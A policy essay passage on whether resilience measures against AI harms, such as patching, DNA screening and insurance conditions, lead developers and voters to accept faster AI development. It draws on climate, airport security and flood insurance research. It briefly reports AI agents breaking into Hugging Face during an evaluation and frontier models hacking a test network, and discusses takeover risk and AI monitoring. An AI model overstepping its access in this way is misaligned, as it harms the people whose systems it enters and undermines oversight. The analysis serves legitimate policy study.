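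Computer models of the world economy support both answers. In *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013) calculate that the best plan is to cut emissions early and spend heavily on adaptation a few decades later. The option to adapt makes the plan cheaper but doesn't justify delaying the cuts. However, in their model countries have already agreed on a limit for greenhouse gases, so adaptation could hardly reduce the total cuts, and the result is mostly about timing.

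In Hartzmark and Shue's model, solar geoengineering weakens the case for cutting emissions at first but strengthens it as carbon builds up. The prospect of geoengineering lowers the best carbon tax today by about 3.4%. Later, each extra tonne adds to the hidden warming that a termination shock would release, and eventually a tonne does more harm than it would without geoengineering. Carbon removal also becomes more valuable, since it is the only way to eliminate what they call "ecological debt". But in their main calculation, geoengineering holds back research on carbon removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with 427 now. Welfare is still higher with geoengineering than without it under most of their assumptions, so the lower tax isn't necessarily a mistake.

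Some AI hardening weakens the case for slowing AI development, and some strengthens it. Hospital backups that halve the damage from any attack weaken the case, because a slowdown would then prevent less harm. Patches that stop today's AI agents but wouldn't stop next year's give a country a reason to want more time before next year's agents arrive. And if a country comes to depend on AI systems to hold off increasingly capable attackers, a failure of those systems will do more damage each year. Solar geoengineering carries a similar risk, because the longer it masks rising emissions, the more sudden warming would follow if it stopped.

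Hardening may do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover, much as reflecting sunlight does nothing to stop ocean acidification. If so, that risk remains nearly as strong a reason to slow AI development. A voter who kept the dangers separate would support a slowdown for that reason as strongly as before, but a voter who thinks of "AI risk" as one thing might support it less.

### Citizens and governments

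Most of these experiments measured what individuals did a few minutes after reading a short text. Governments decide on emissions under pressure from industries, treasuries and other governments, and they might use protection as an excuse to do less about emissions even if no voter's opinion had changed.

The evidence on governments that receive adaptation funding is encouraging. In *Adaptation Funding and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Djoundourian, Marrouch and Sayour compared developing countries that received international adaptation funding with similar countries that didn't, before and after a fund approved the money. Carbon dioxide emissions fell in the recipients relative to the others, but they found no significant change in methane or other greenhouse gases. The carbon dioxide effect disappeared when they assigned approval dates at random, as it should if the funding caused it.

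The reported halo effect may have another explanation, because countries that win grants may also have more capable environment ministries, which would have cut emissions anyway. The money also came from outside, and a government that had to pay for its own sea walls might take the money from its clean energy budget.

In European cities, policies to cut emissions and policies to adapt to climate change tend to go together. *Does mitigation shape adaptation?* (2020) examined 261 cities and found that those that monitored their emission policies were more likely to adopt adaptation policies, while those that had only promised to cut emissions were not. This suggests that capable city governments do both, but it can't show what happens to emission cuts after a city has built flood defences.

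Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, reviewed the debate and found that researchers disagree largely because they study different things. Those who study individuals define the problem narrowly and leave out the political and economic setting, while those who study institutions are more likely to see delay. Carton and colleagues favour studying institutions, and the spread of "net zero" targets supports that choice, because a government with such a target can plan to emit more now and remove the carbon later. Many national climate plans do rely heavily on removal. This can happen without anyone feeling reassured, because the accounting allows it. It is much harder to prove that a government would have cut emissions more without the option of removal, which is probably why people can still dispute that removal causes delay.

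Politicians have used protection as an argument against limits. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, promoted geoengineering at a few billion dollars a year as an alternative to a bill that would have capped emissions. Florida began a large programme of flood defences in 2021, and in 2024 its governor signed a law deleting most references to climate change from the state's statutes. Adaptation can appeal to people who dislike climate policy, although *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* found that this depends on their party and on how the adaptation is described.

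Gingrich and Florida's governor opposed emission limits anyway, so protection gave them an argument but probably didn't motivate their opposition. The argument would matter more if it persuaded undecided legislators, and nobody has measured whether it does. Talbot Andrews and colleagues found a hint of another problem in a game about climate disaster. Players acting as citizens didn't reduce their prevention efforts when geoengineering was available, but players acting as policymakers expected them to. Officials who share that belief might withhold useful protection from people who would have kept up their efforts.

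### Opinion and politics on AI

No published study seems to have tested directly whether hearing about society's defences changes support for AI regulation or for a slowdown. The closest study, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, used three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether headlines about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as spreading bias and false information. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. So concern about one AI danger need not reduce concern about another, but the experiments did not test the effect of hearing about protection.

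Public support for AI rules in the United States is already high. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible. In Pew Research Center surveys published the same year, 58% worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, and half were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. These figures reflect what people say when asked about AI and don't measure how many would change their vote over it.

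They also suggest that public opinion isn't the main obstacle to regulation. If four in five Americans already favour rules that slow AI down and Congress hasn't passed them, a fall in support to three in four would probably change little. Complacency among a few dozen legislators could matter much more.

Since 2023, American policy has combined protective measures first with rules for AI developers and later with deregulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report their safety tests. It also told agencies to arrange screening of synthetic DNA orders and to assess AI's dangers to critical infrastructure. In July 2025, six months after President Trump revoked that order, his administration's *America's AI Action Plan* proposed DNA screening for institutions that receive federal research money, and a centre for sharing warnings about AI threats to infrastructure. It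 also told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding whether to fund AI projects there.

The second Trump administration therefore kept much of the hardening but dropped developers' reporting duty, leaving resilience in place of rules. The hardening didn't cause this deregulation. Trump revoked the reporting duty first, citing innovation and American leadership. But officials can point to the hardening when asked what they are doing about the danger.

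The European Union adopted laws for both prevention and protection in 2024. The AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make software and connected devices more secure. When the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay parts of the AI Act, it mainly cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, rather than claiming that Europe was already well protected.

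### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could adapt the climate experiments to AI quite cheaply. They would tell participants that the study covered several current topics, ask about their politics and views on AI, and then randomly assign each person to read one of five texts.

| Group | Text | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unrelated topic | Starting level of support |
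| 2 | Dangers of AI, including misuse and takeover | Against group 1: the effect of hearing about danger |
| 3 | The same, plus a balanced account of patches, DNA screening and hospital backups | Against group 2: the effect of hearing about protection |
| 4 | The same, with an optimistic account of those measures | Against group 3: the effect of overselling |
| 5 | The balanced account, plus a sentence saying that the measures would do little against takeover | Against group 3: whether people wrongly extend their reassurance |

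Participants would then say how they would vote on a specific proposal, such as Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new frontier models, and rate the dangers of misuse and takeover separately. They could also divide real money between themselves and an organization that campaigns for AI regulation. If support starts at 80%, a study with about 1,100 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 75%. Detecting a fall to 78% would require about 6,500 in each.

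The climate results suggest that group 3 would differ little from group 2. Patches and backups are dull, like irrigation, and are unlikely to frighten anyone into supporting regulation. A rehearsal for shutting down the power grid could frighten people into supporting it, as aerosols might. The text most likely to reduce support may be one about AI systems that monitor other AI systems, since such monitoring, like carbon capture, offers a clean technical solution.

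A second version should ask legislators and their staff to divide a budget between hardening and a regulator, and to vote on a bill. Researchers would first tell half of them that a large resilience programme had already been funded. There are far fewer legislators than voters, so researchers would have to recruit from many state legislatures and accept a less precise estimate.

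## Protection that reassures without protecting

A politician can announce a resilience programme years before anyone knows whether it works, and people may start accepting more risk as soon as they hear about it. If the programme protects nobody, nothing offsets that extra risk, as with the tenants whose sprinklers had no water supply.

### Security theatre

The security expert Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Mother Jones (2009) quotes an example of his, a guard who checks photo IDs in an office lobby. The guard looks official, but nobody has explained why a visitor with a photo ID is less dangerous than one without. Schneier thinks such measures spread because frightened people want their leaders to do something, and leaders choose something the public can see.

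Officials sometimes call their own agencies' measures security theatre. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, confiscated cigarette lighters for two years in response to a failed shoe bombing. *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007) reports that TSA chief Kip Hawley then dropped the ban and called it security theatre, because terrorists had other ways to set off a bomb.

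But Schneier also defended some security theater (*In Praise of Security Theater*, 2007). He had visited a maternity ward that put an electronic tag on every baby's ankle to prevent kidnapping. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly 1 in 375,000, and the rate had since fallen. The tags could therefore prevent very little, but they helped parents stay calm when a doctor took the baby away for a test. Schneier made the same case for the soldiers who stood in airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks. Fear of flying was itself dangerous because it led people to drive instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 more American road deaths than usual in the following year.

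Schneier judges a measure by whether it brings people's feelings closer to the facts. Security theatre helps people who are more afraid than they should be and harms people who aren't afraid enough, and he thinks politicians and companies mostly use it to avoid the harder work of real security. Applying his test requires knowing the true risk. A hospital can look up the abduction rate, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI takeover. There is therefore no good way to tell whether a measure that calms people about takeover corrects an exaggerated fear or creates false confidence.

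### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke found something similar in official plans for rebuilding after a nuclear war, evacuating the area around a damaged reactor and cleaning up huge oil spills. He calls them "fantasy documents" because the planners had no experience of managing such a disaster and no realistic chance of doing so. The plans still helped the organisations that wrote them by suggesting that somebody was in control.

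One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound on 24 March 1989 and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. The oil companies' plan had promised equipment at the scene within about five hours, but the barge meant to carry it was out of service, and it took more than twelve hours to arrive. Even a prompt response would probably have recovered only a small part of the oil, because nobody had ever recovered a much larger share from a spill that size. Many local people had once dreaded such a disaster but had come to discount it. The plans may have reassured them, but so would nearly twelve years of tanker traffic without a major spill.

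The lesson hadn't spread far by 2010, when a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke about the company's apparent lack of a plan for the worst case. BP's spill plan for the region listed walruses, which don't live there, among the animals to protect.

An emergency plan can also hold a technology back if someone with power doesn't believe it will work. Nuclear reactors in the United States needed an approved evacuation plan to operate, so an unconvincing plan was an obstacle. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that people could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham nuclear plant and refused to take part in the planning. The plant never operated commercially. AI developers generally need no such approval before they train a model.

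A plan to regain control after an AI takeover would be a fantasy document from the start, but some other AI plans could become fantasy documents gradually. A power company might plan to run its network by hand if its AI system failed. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers over time and leave people fewer opportunities to step in. Once the last operators who know the manual controls retire, the company would still have its plan but nobody able to carry it out.

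### What the airport tests found

In 2015 auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to take mock explosives and weapons through airport checkpoints, and screeners reportedly missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. According to The Washington Times (2015), the department's inspector general, John Roth, told senators that the testers were ordinary auditors, which undercut the department's explanation for the failures. Seventy attempts is a small sample, but even allowing generously for chance, the screeners' true detection rate was probably no higher than about one in eight.

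Roth (2015) blamed both people and machines, and complained that his office had published more than 115 reports on the TSA since 2004. After another round of tests at eight airports that year, he said "layers of security" were "simply missing" (The Washington Times, September 2015). The TSA's acting head had lost his job by then.

Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the TSA's internal tests had already produced similar results. The agency therefore knew how weak its checkpoints were, but passengers deciding whether to fly did not.

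The tests measured detection, and screening may still deter a plotter who doesn't know how often it fails. Passengers probably came to little harm by overrating screening, because very few people try to bring down an aeroplane. A similar mistake about AI could do far more harm, because the people reassured might include those who decide how fast to develop it.

### Do visible measures reassure people?

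The Police Foundation's *Armed reassurance?* argues that armed police may suggest both that someone is in control and that there is something to fear. Kevin Grosskopf found each reaction in studies at the University of Florida, described in officeinsight's *Concurrents*. People thinking about ordinary crime judged theft or assault three to six times less likely in places with obvious security. When Grosskopf prompted students to think about terrorism instead, pictures of armed guards, cameras and razor wire made them suspicious and afraid.

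*Security interventions and perceived safety and threat following workplace terrorism* (2020) reports surveys of ministry staff taken 10, 22 and 34 months after a terrorist's car bomb killed eight people in Oslo's government district in July 2011. The researchers compared the staff's answers (1,493 people took part at first and 1,009 at the end) with the barriers, guards and security doors at each ministry. Staff in ministries with more visible security felt somewhat safer. The link looked very strong until the researchers allowed for the passage of time, which weakened it because people were recovering while the ministries were adding barriers. The effect on whether staff expected another attack was unclear. Evacuation training had no detectable link with how safe staff felt or whether they expected another attack, which suggests that an organisation can teach people what to do in an emergency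 without making them overconfident.

Information seems to reassure people more reliably than guards do. In three experiments, *When the "Laws of Fear" Do Not Apply* found that people who learned about effective counterterrorism were more confident that the government could protect them, and more willing to travel to places with a prominent risk of terrorism, than people who read only about terrorism. That is close to risk compensation, although the experiments measured willingness to travel, not actual trips.

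As in the geoengineering experiments, people's reactions to a remedy depend largely on how they hear about it. An AI company or minister who announces that a specific danger is under control is therefore more likely to create false confidence than a hospital that runs an evacuation drill.

### When people overrate a protection

Suppose AI-assisted attacks do 100 units of harm a year. Developers and officials believe a new defence will halve that harm, but it actually cuts it by 5%. They allow faster development, and harm rises in proportion to the pace.

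| Rise in pace | Harm if the defence halves it | Offset ratio | Harm if the defence cuts it by 5% | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| 5.3% | 52.6 | 0.05 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 55 | 0.1 | 104.5 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 60 | 0.2 | 114 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 75 | 0.5 | 142.5 | 9.5 |

If the defence worked as well as they believe, a 20% faster pace would use up a fifth of its benefit, which would be an ordinary offset by road safety standards. With the weaker defence, the same decision leaves society worse off than if nobody had built a defence. The weaker defence's offset ratio is 19 times as large in every row, because the faster pace multiplies 95 units of harm instead of 50, and the benefit that can absorb the increase is 5 units instead of 50. At a 20% faster pace, a defence has to cut harm by at least a sixth to break even.

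Most of the damage comes from the mistaken belief. If developers knew the true figure and again used up a fifth of the benefit they expected, they would speed up by only about 1%, and harm would be 96. So a weak defence does little damage if everyone knows it is weak.

People can also underrate a protection, and one they have never heard of can't lead them to take extra risks. *Security Theatre*, a blog post, quotes Schneier's view that the best defences against terrorism, such as investigation and intelligence, are "largely invisible".

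### How quickly a real defence can lapse

In AI, a defence that works when people install it can fail a few months later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well AI models can hack. It built the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

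AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

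| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was also small, lacked some protections a real company might use, and ran software without the latest updates. However, AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could have improved the models' results.

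The test shows how far a defence can fall behind without anyone weakening it, although it doesn't show that these models could break into any well-run company. A company with an identical network could have tested it against GPT-5.6 Sol and truthfully published a perfect score, but that score would have been badly misleading once the next models arrived. Even AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker test network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

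How often a defender should retest depends on how quickly AI models get better at hacking. AISI measures this partly by the length of hacking task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models beat that trend too. If breaking into a network takes six times as much expert work as the best model can manage, the network would be safe for about 21 months at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. A company that scheduled its next test using the older estimate could spend about nine months trusting a defence that no longer worked.

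Similarly, the NCSC thinks a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

### How to tell real hardening from symbolic hardening

The airport and network tests suggest looking for evidence that someone has attacked the defence with the best tools a real attacker might have, repeated the attack as AI models improved, and published how often the attacks succeeded. It also helps if the tester is free to give the customer a failing result, as William Merrill's electrical laboratory was.

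| Measure | What a symbolic version offers | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Software patches | A count of patches released | Current AI models can no longer break into the systems that installed them |
| Hospital backups | A written recovery plan | Staff restored patient records within a set time in an unannounced drill |
| Screening of DNA orders | A company policy | Suppliers caught disguised test orders |
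| Vaccine stockpile | A number of doses bought | Health workers delivered usable doses during an exercise |
| Emergency shutdown of AI systems | A list of officials to call | Operators shut down a real system while essential services kept running |

OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks security firms to test defences continuously against frontier models, and to judge progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Counts of activity can mislead even when the activity is real. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. That is substantial hardening, but the count doesn't show how many flaws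 remain or how many hospitals have installed the patches.

Publishing a defence's failures can help attackers, who can read the results too. A tester can reduce this risk by publishing how often the defence failed and giving the details privately to the people who can repair it. Keeping the failure rate secret would preserve some deterrence, but it would also let developers and ministers go on overrating the defence.

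### The charge of safetywashing

Around 2022, people worried about AI began to accuse companies of "safetywashing", a term modeled on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment. The charge was easy to make then because outsiders could check so little. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues gave it some statistical support when they found that scores on many supposed safety tests rose with models' general ability, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

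Critics also doubted the companies' safety frameworks, which Anthropic and OpenAI first published in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities, and the company says it will restrict or withhold a model that reaches them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) accepts that this was new, but points out that each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the rules.

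Outsiders can now check more. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems and publishes some of its findings, and California and New York have passed incident-reporting laws. Companies have also withheld some models from general release, to their own disadvantage. The criticism has changed as a result. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (September 2026), Legum called Amodei's proposals for pacing "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Anthropic's pretraining delay two months later answers only a little of that criticism if Lifland's group is right that its effect will be a matter of days.

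In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the broader suspicion that companies warn about AI to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. He also notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can write fantasy documents too, so it is no evidence that the safeguards work. The offset depends on how much a safeguard protects people and how much they think it does, whatever its makers' motives.

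### In defence of imperfect measures

Very few protections would pass every test when new, and waiting for a perfect one could be worse than starting with a poor one. After a large AI-assisted attack, panic might add to the harm, for instance if depositors rushed to withdraw their money from banks that the attackers had barely touched. A visible inspection could help calm depositors even if it found nothing, provided the banks were sound.

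Imperfect measures can also stop ordinary attackers. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but none of the weaknesses these attacks exploited was new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A hospital that updates its software promptly and limits who can use its systems will stop some of them, even if it couldn't stop GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who make this a weekly habit will also find it easier to add stronger measures later. Habits are less useful when they come from exercises that have little to do with the danger, such as the civil defence drills of the 1950s.

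Exposing poor measures sometimes leads to better ones. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required better response plans and double-hulled tankers, and the pipeline's operators began escorting loaded tankers through Prince William Sound. The airport tests had a weaker effect. The Washington Free Beacon's *Problems Persist in TSA Efforts to Protect Air Passengers* reports that in 2016 Roth credited a year of audits with making the TSA assess its failings honestly, though he still thought the agency exposed passengers to unacceptable risks. In 2017 ABC News reported that screeners were still failing about 80% of covert tests.

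Alaska's tanker operators improved their plan after a disaster, whereas auditors could expose the TSA's failures without anyone being hurt. Preparations for AI takeover can improve only through harmless tests like those audits. A government that rehearses shutting down a data centre may discover that nobody answers the operator's emergency number at night, and it can fix that the next morning.

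## Designing resilience so that less of it is offset

A government that fixes gaps like that one still has to choose which protections to build, and some give AI developers much more reason to speed up than others. Trammell's 2024 article, which set out his single-developer model, ends with advice on choosing safety work. He assumed that the only aim was to raise the chance of survival, but most of the advice also applies to hardening.

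### Trammell's advice

Trammell prefers safety work that takes effect long before developers can respond to it, because it gives full protection until they do. Suppose a defence prevents 40 units of harm a year and lasts three years before attackers' AI models outgrow it. It would prevent 120 units if nobody changed their behaviour. Once developers adjust, their faster pace adds 50 units of harm a year. If they adjust after six months, they add 125 units and the defence backfires slightly. If they take two years, they add only 50, an offset ratio of about 0.4. If they kept up the faster pace after the defence had failed, though, the delay would only postpone the harm. A company can bring a release forward within weeks, but training a much larger model takes longer because it requires more chips and electricity. Defences that mainly make an early release more tempting will therefore lose their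 benefit soonest.

He also recommends improving the safety of systems that developers were going to deploy anyway, but not of much more dangerous ones. In an invented example, a company can sell either a modest system worth 10 units to it or a powerful one worth 16, and a disaster would leave it with nothing.

| Protection | Modest system: risk, expected payoff | Powerful system: risk, expected payoff | What the company sells | Chance of disaster |
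|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 9.0 | 50%, 8.0 | Modest | 10% |
| Halves the modest system's risk | 5%, 9.5 | 50%, 8.0 | Modest | 5% |
| Halves both risks | 5%, 9.5 | 25%, 12.0 | Powerful | 25% |
| Halves both risks, and a law bans the powerful system | 5%, 9.5 | – | Modest | 5% |

Halving both risks makes a disaster two and a half times as likely, because the powerful system becomes worth the risk. Banning that system restores the benefit of halving the risks, so Trammell also suggests policies that combine safety work with a limit on capability.

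Patching flaws that current models can find helps almost only with the modest system, since a stronger model will find other flaws. A recovery plan that limits the damage from any attack makes stronger models less dangerous too. But protection against today's systems leaves people exposed if a developer builds a stronger one anyway, and Trammell accepts that there are many other reasons to work on the most capable systems. One is that many people may already be making deployed systems safer, so extra work there could crowd out theirs.

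Trammell would rather people underrate a protection than overrate it. The extreme case would be making AI safer in secret, but he doubts this is possible because a developer has to know about a safety technique to use it. Secrecy is easier with hardening, since a hospital can install backups without telling any AI company. If developers underrate the danger itself, he suggests demonstrating it to them, for example by testing what their models can do.

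Another part of his advice is to direct some kinds of safety work towards systems whose developers place less value on life without AI, because in his model developers who value it highly tend to offset more of a protection. This is hard to apply to hardening, because a patch protects a hospital against every developer's models.

### How large an improvement has to be

In the race model that Modeling Cooperation describes, companies can compete away a small safety improvement but not a large enough one. Suppose rival companies could use up 10 units of extra safety before further performance became too expensive. They would compete away all of a 4-unit programme, but a 15-unit programme would leave 5 units. Three 4-unit programmes would leave 2 units if the limit on performance stayed fixed. If new technology raised that limit by 4 units every year, an annual 4-unit programme would never leave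 the companies any safer, while a single 15-unit programme would leave them safer for about 15 months. A funder might therefore do better to remove one danger almost entirely, for instance by getting every DNA supplier to screen orders, than to reduce ten dangers slightly.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, steady improvement works better, because a sudden jump in preparedness gives cautious firms room to race. The two results apply in different circumstances. If competition pushes companies to offset each improvement by taking more risk, a small improvement is wasted. If they have agreed to stay within what society can handle, steady improvement makes the agreement easier to keep.

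### Insurance with conditions

A limit on capability usually needs a law, but anyone who provides protection can attach conditions to it. Insurers have long done so. Trout describes how they inspect policyholders, charge careful ones less, exclude some losses and refuse to pay when a policyholder has broken the terms. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers reactor operators' liability, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts its premiums based on what inspectors find at each plant. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that safer American drivers were more likely to volunteer to let their insurer monitor them, and that those who volunteered then became 30% safer still.

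Insurers can set conditions for coverage even when they can't price a risk accurately. Cyber insurers may require a company's staff to use more than a password to log in. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

Exclusions are less reliable. Having to pay for an excluded loss can keep a company careful, but only if it could afford to. No developer could pay for a pandemic, so excluding pandemics would hardly change a developer's incentives, and it would leave the insurer no reason to check for that danger. Trout's proposed insurance requirement therefore wouldn't let insurers exclude such disasters. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites evidence that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damning information.

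Protection can encourage more risk-taking when it comes without conditions. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### Flood discounts for safer towns

FEMA, which runs the US national flood insurance programme, uses its Community Rating System to give policyholders a discount of 5% to 45% if their community does more than the minimum to manage floods. Communities earn points for measures such as raising buildings, clearing floodplains and telling residents about their flood risk.

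Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) compared 22 years of claims from insured communities and found that the reduction in damage roughly matched the discount. Communities with a 15% discount, for example, had 18% less damage than those outside the system. *Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation* (2023) estimates the avoided damage between 1998 and 2020 at $11.4 billion and the discounts at $12.1 billion. Work such as moving, raising or floodproofing buildings was associated with 20–30% fewer claims, but many other activities that earned points had no detectable effect.

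Communities that join tend to be larger and richer, so the discount may not have caused all of the difference. Jon Nelson, a researcher at Brown University, interviewed officials in Rhode Island and concluded that the discount mostly rewarded towns for what they had already done, according to Scientific American's *Cities ‘Game’ Federal Program Meant to Reduce Flood Risk*. Small towns lacked staff for the paperwork, and residents didn't ask their officials to join because they had never heard of the discount. Resources for the Future's *After Floods, Communities Invest in Resilience Measures. But Is It Enough?* reports that most members earn discounts of only 5–15%, which may be too little to matter. *Flood Insurance and Claims* (Frimpong, Petrolia and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% less damage in Alabama and Mississippi communities that had earned a 25% discount and no effect in those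 that had earned less.

The discount can also cause the kind of offset it should prevent, because it goes to policyholders and so makes living on a floodplain cheaper. In Florida, by one estimate, housing permits and starts were up to 30% higher in member communities than in others. The increase came from inland counties. There was no sign of one on the coast, where the flood danger is greater, perhaps because the building rules cost more to follow there. If that explanation is right, strict conditions prevented the offset where it would have done most harm. Gourevitch and Pinter suggest giving the money to local governments instead and requiring them to spend it on flood protection.

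Some planners told Nelson that the discount also gave them "leverage against developers", because they could refuse to allow building on a floodplain by arguing that the whole community would lose its discount. An official who wants to delay a risky AI release could make a similar argument if the country would lose something definite by allowing it.

### Reporting duties and published risks

To influence AI developers, a government would have to make incident reporting a condition of something they want, such as contracts or help in protecting model weights from theft. Making it a condition of funding for hospitals' backup systems wouldn't be enough, because hospitals don't decide when a developer releases a model. The benefit to developers would also have to be large. If admitting an incident would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales, and hidden incidents come to light half the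 time, the developer gains by reporting only if it would lose more than $400 million if caught hiding it. Few grants are that large, so a reporting duty probably needs legal penalties as well.

Officials could also publish an estimate of the remaining risk whenever they announce a defence. If a minister says only that patching has cut the harm from AI-assisted attacks by 40%, people may relax. The minister could add that 60% of the harm remains, that the estimate applies only to current models, and that patches do little against AI takeover. No one has a reliable figure for takeover risk, so the announcement would have to describe in words which takeover risks the defence doesn't reduce.

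Shared risk estimates are especially useful in a race. Trout points out that the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. An estimate that corrected that company's view would help even if it didn't change the industry's average opinion. But honest estimates can also reassure a developer that had overestimated the danger, and that developer might then speed up.

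### Four measures compared

The table applies these tests to four measures that a government might consider.

| Measure | Who sees it | Who could respond, and how | How fast | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of protective equipment | Mainly health officials and suppliers | Developers could release models with more biological skill; ministries could cut other preparations | Over years, if at all | Pandemics, including one that an AI system started to gain control |
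| Software patching programme | Developers and attackers, who can test it | Developers could release models with hacking skills sooner; attackers could look for other flaws | Within weeks | Cyberattacks, and to some extent AI agents that hijack computers |
| Mandatory incident reporting with power to halt deployment | Developers and regulators | Developers could take more care or hide incidents; governments could drop other rules | Possibly before the law takes effect | Any harm that gives warning, including takeover if the power covers unreleased systems |
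| Public awareness campaign | Almost everyone | Users could become more or less careful; voters could change their demands | Within days | Fraud and other everyday harms, but not takeover directly |

The stockpile would probably lose the least of its benefit, because a developer is unlikely to consider it when setting a release date. Respirators do filter out a virus whether or not an AI system helped design it, so in principle they make more capable models less dangerous too, and Trammell's developer offsets that kind of protection most. But the health ministry is more likely to respond to the stockpile than the developer is, for example by monitoring disease less closely because its warehouses are full.

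Patching does more good immediately but is easier to offset. In the earlier example of a model that could exploit 1,000 flaws, repairing them twice as fast only brought the release forward. If a law had fixed the wait at the original nine weeks, defenders would have repaired all 1,000 flaws by the end of the fifth week. The faster repair would then have made the public safer instead of leading to an earlier release.

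Mandatory reporting with a power to halt deployment could supply the limit that patching needs, though it isn't hardening, because it changes which AI systems people use. It would remove Hedlund's condition of control, since a developer that feels safer still can't release a model that a regulator has blocked. But a power to halt only deployment would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because that happened during an evaluation. To help against takeover, the power must also cover training and the use of models inside the company, and inspectors need access to the company's logs in case it underreports.

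An awareness campaign offers little direct protection, so there is little for anyone to offset. It could still do harm by overstating how much it protects people. For example, people who hear that they can now spot AI-assisted fraud may give an AI agent access to their bank accounts. A campaign can affect the risk of AI takeover only indirectly, by changing how many people support laws that might prevent it.

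A government that could afford only two of these measures should probably choose patching and mandatory reporting. Patching reduces a harm that is already happening, and the power to halt a release stops developers from using all of the gain to move faster. The stockpile would be the next choice because it works reasonably well without a limit on developers.

### Secrecy, lobbying and delay

Keeping defences secret might reduce offsetting if people offset only the protection they notice, but legislators then couldn't check whether the money had bought anything, and symbolic hardening would be easy to hide. Secrecy may also be unnecessary. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example of shatterproof windscreens, which don't encourage people to drive faster. The windscreens aren't secret, but drivers have no reason to think about them. A government can likewise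 publish its budget and test results without holding a publicity event each time it patches a hospital's systems.

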